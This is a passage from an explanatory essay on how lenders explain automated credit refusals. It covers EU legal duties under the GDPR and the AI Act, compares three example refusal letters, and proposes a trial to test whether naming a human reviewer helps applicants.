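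The notes could spread bad habits just as easily, for example if an officer copies a colleague's unfair refusal. They also let managers see who disagrees with the system, which may discourage staff from disagreeing.

### Whom the law obliges to explain

A lender could adopt all of this voluntarily. If our lender served customers in the European Union, it would also have legal duties to explain, which differ from the liability rules that determine who pays for harm.

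Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person has explicitly consented. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

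For years, scholars disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice largely settled the matter on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual does. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

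The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be accurate, and the rejection of bare formulas requires it to be meaningful. The ruling turns these two NIST principles into duties that a company owes to a person. It also covers firms that only supply a score, because the court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. An agency therefore can't avoid these duties on the grounds that the lender sent the refusal.

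If our lender bases a significant decision on a high-risk system, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires the lender, as the deployer, to clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the applicant asks. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 covers decisions that staff make with the system's help. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs automatically. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such logs let regulators check whether a system operated as intended.

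Under the act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 at the latest. An applicant refused credit before then can more safely rely on the GDPR.

None of these provisions requires a refusal letter to name the person who can change the result. A lender can comply by explaining the score and offering "human intervention" at a general email address, without telling the applicant who, if anyone, reads the emails.

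### Three versions of the refusal

The first version uses mental-state language:

> Our system considered your application carefully. It liked your income but felt uneasy about your two missed payments, and it decided not to offer you a loan.

The second uses technical language:

> Your application scored 3 points. It gained 8 for income and 1 for time at address, and lost 6 for missed payments. Applications that score below 5 do not qualify.

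The third identifies who is responsible and what the applicant can do:

> We have refused your application. We gave you 8 points for your income and 1 for your year at your address, and took off 6 for two missed payments. Your score is 3, and our credit committee has set the minimum at 5. With one missed payment you would have scored 6, and we would have approved the loan. If our records are wrong, or there were reasons for the missed payments that our formula doesn't count, you can write to Ruth Adeyemi, our head of lending reviews. She can overturn this decision and will send you her reasons within 14 days. If you disagree with her, you can take your complaint to the financial ombudsman for free.

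| Test | Mental-state letter | Technical letter | Letter naming those responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives a reason | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the applicant what would change the result | No | Only if they do the sum | Yes |
| Reflects how the score came about | Only partly, since nothing in the formula felt uneasy | Yes | Yes |
| Admits what the formula leaves out | No | No | Yes |
| Identifies who set the threshold | No | No | Yes |
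| Identifies someone who can change the decision | No | No | Yes |
| Gives a route to an outside forum | No | No | Yes |
| Justifies three points per missed payment | No | No | No |

In a letter, as in a sentence, how to describe the system and whether to name the people responsible are separate choices. If the lender added the last letter's second paragraph to the mental-state letter, the applicant would know whom to write to, but the explanation of the score would be no more accurate. Replacing "decided" with "scored" corrects the description of the system but doesn't give the applicant a right of review.

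A lender should word its explanations carefully and name somebody with the power to consider an applicant's circumstances. If it could change only one, the naming would probably help applicants more. The experiments on wording found at most weak effects on whom people hold responsible, while an applicant who was in hospital can't get the loan unless somebody has the power to consider that fact.

The named reviewer could easily become one of Elish's moral crumple zones. If Ruth Adeyemi has no authority over the formula, gets ten minutes per file and reports to a manager who dislikes reversals, the lender has merely given angry customers somebody to blame. The letter therefore names the committee as well, and Adeyemi needs the log, enough time and the authority to reverse a refusal. An auditor could count how often reviewers do so. If they had upheld all of the last 500 refusals, including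 those that rested on bank errors, the offer of a review would be worth very little.

No version justifies the penalty. A letter has limited space, and the reasoning belongs in the records of how the lender commissioned and built the model. But an ombudsman who asks why the penalty for a missed payment is three points should receive an answer based on those records, and the lender should be prepared to change the penalty if the answer is poor.

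### What nobody has tested

The third letter's advantages follow mostly from logic, since nobody can write to a reviewer they have never heard of. The experiments on wording do not show whether real applicants would use the letter. Applicants may not read as far as the second paragraph, or they may take the detailed figures as a sign that arguing is pointless.

A lender could find out by sending four versions of the letter, with either mental-state or technical wording, and with or without the names and the route of appeal. It could then record how many applicants asked for a review, how many found a genuine error and whom they thought responsible. Suppose 10% normally ask for a review and the names raise this to 15%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the conventional 5% significance level would require about 1,400 refused applicants, which a large lender would have quickly. For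 the trial to be fair, everybody in it must be able to get a review, whichever letter they received.

The framework behind the letter is also untested as a whole. Cobbe and colleagues set out which records to consider, but they don't compare lenders that keep those records with lenders that don't. Such a comparison would have to measure whether people who were wrongly refused loans later got them, and how long it took.
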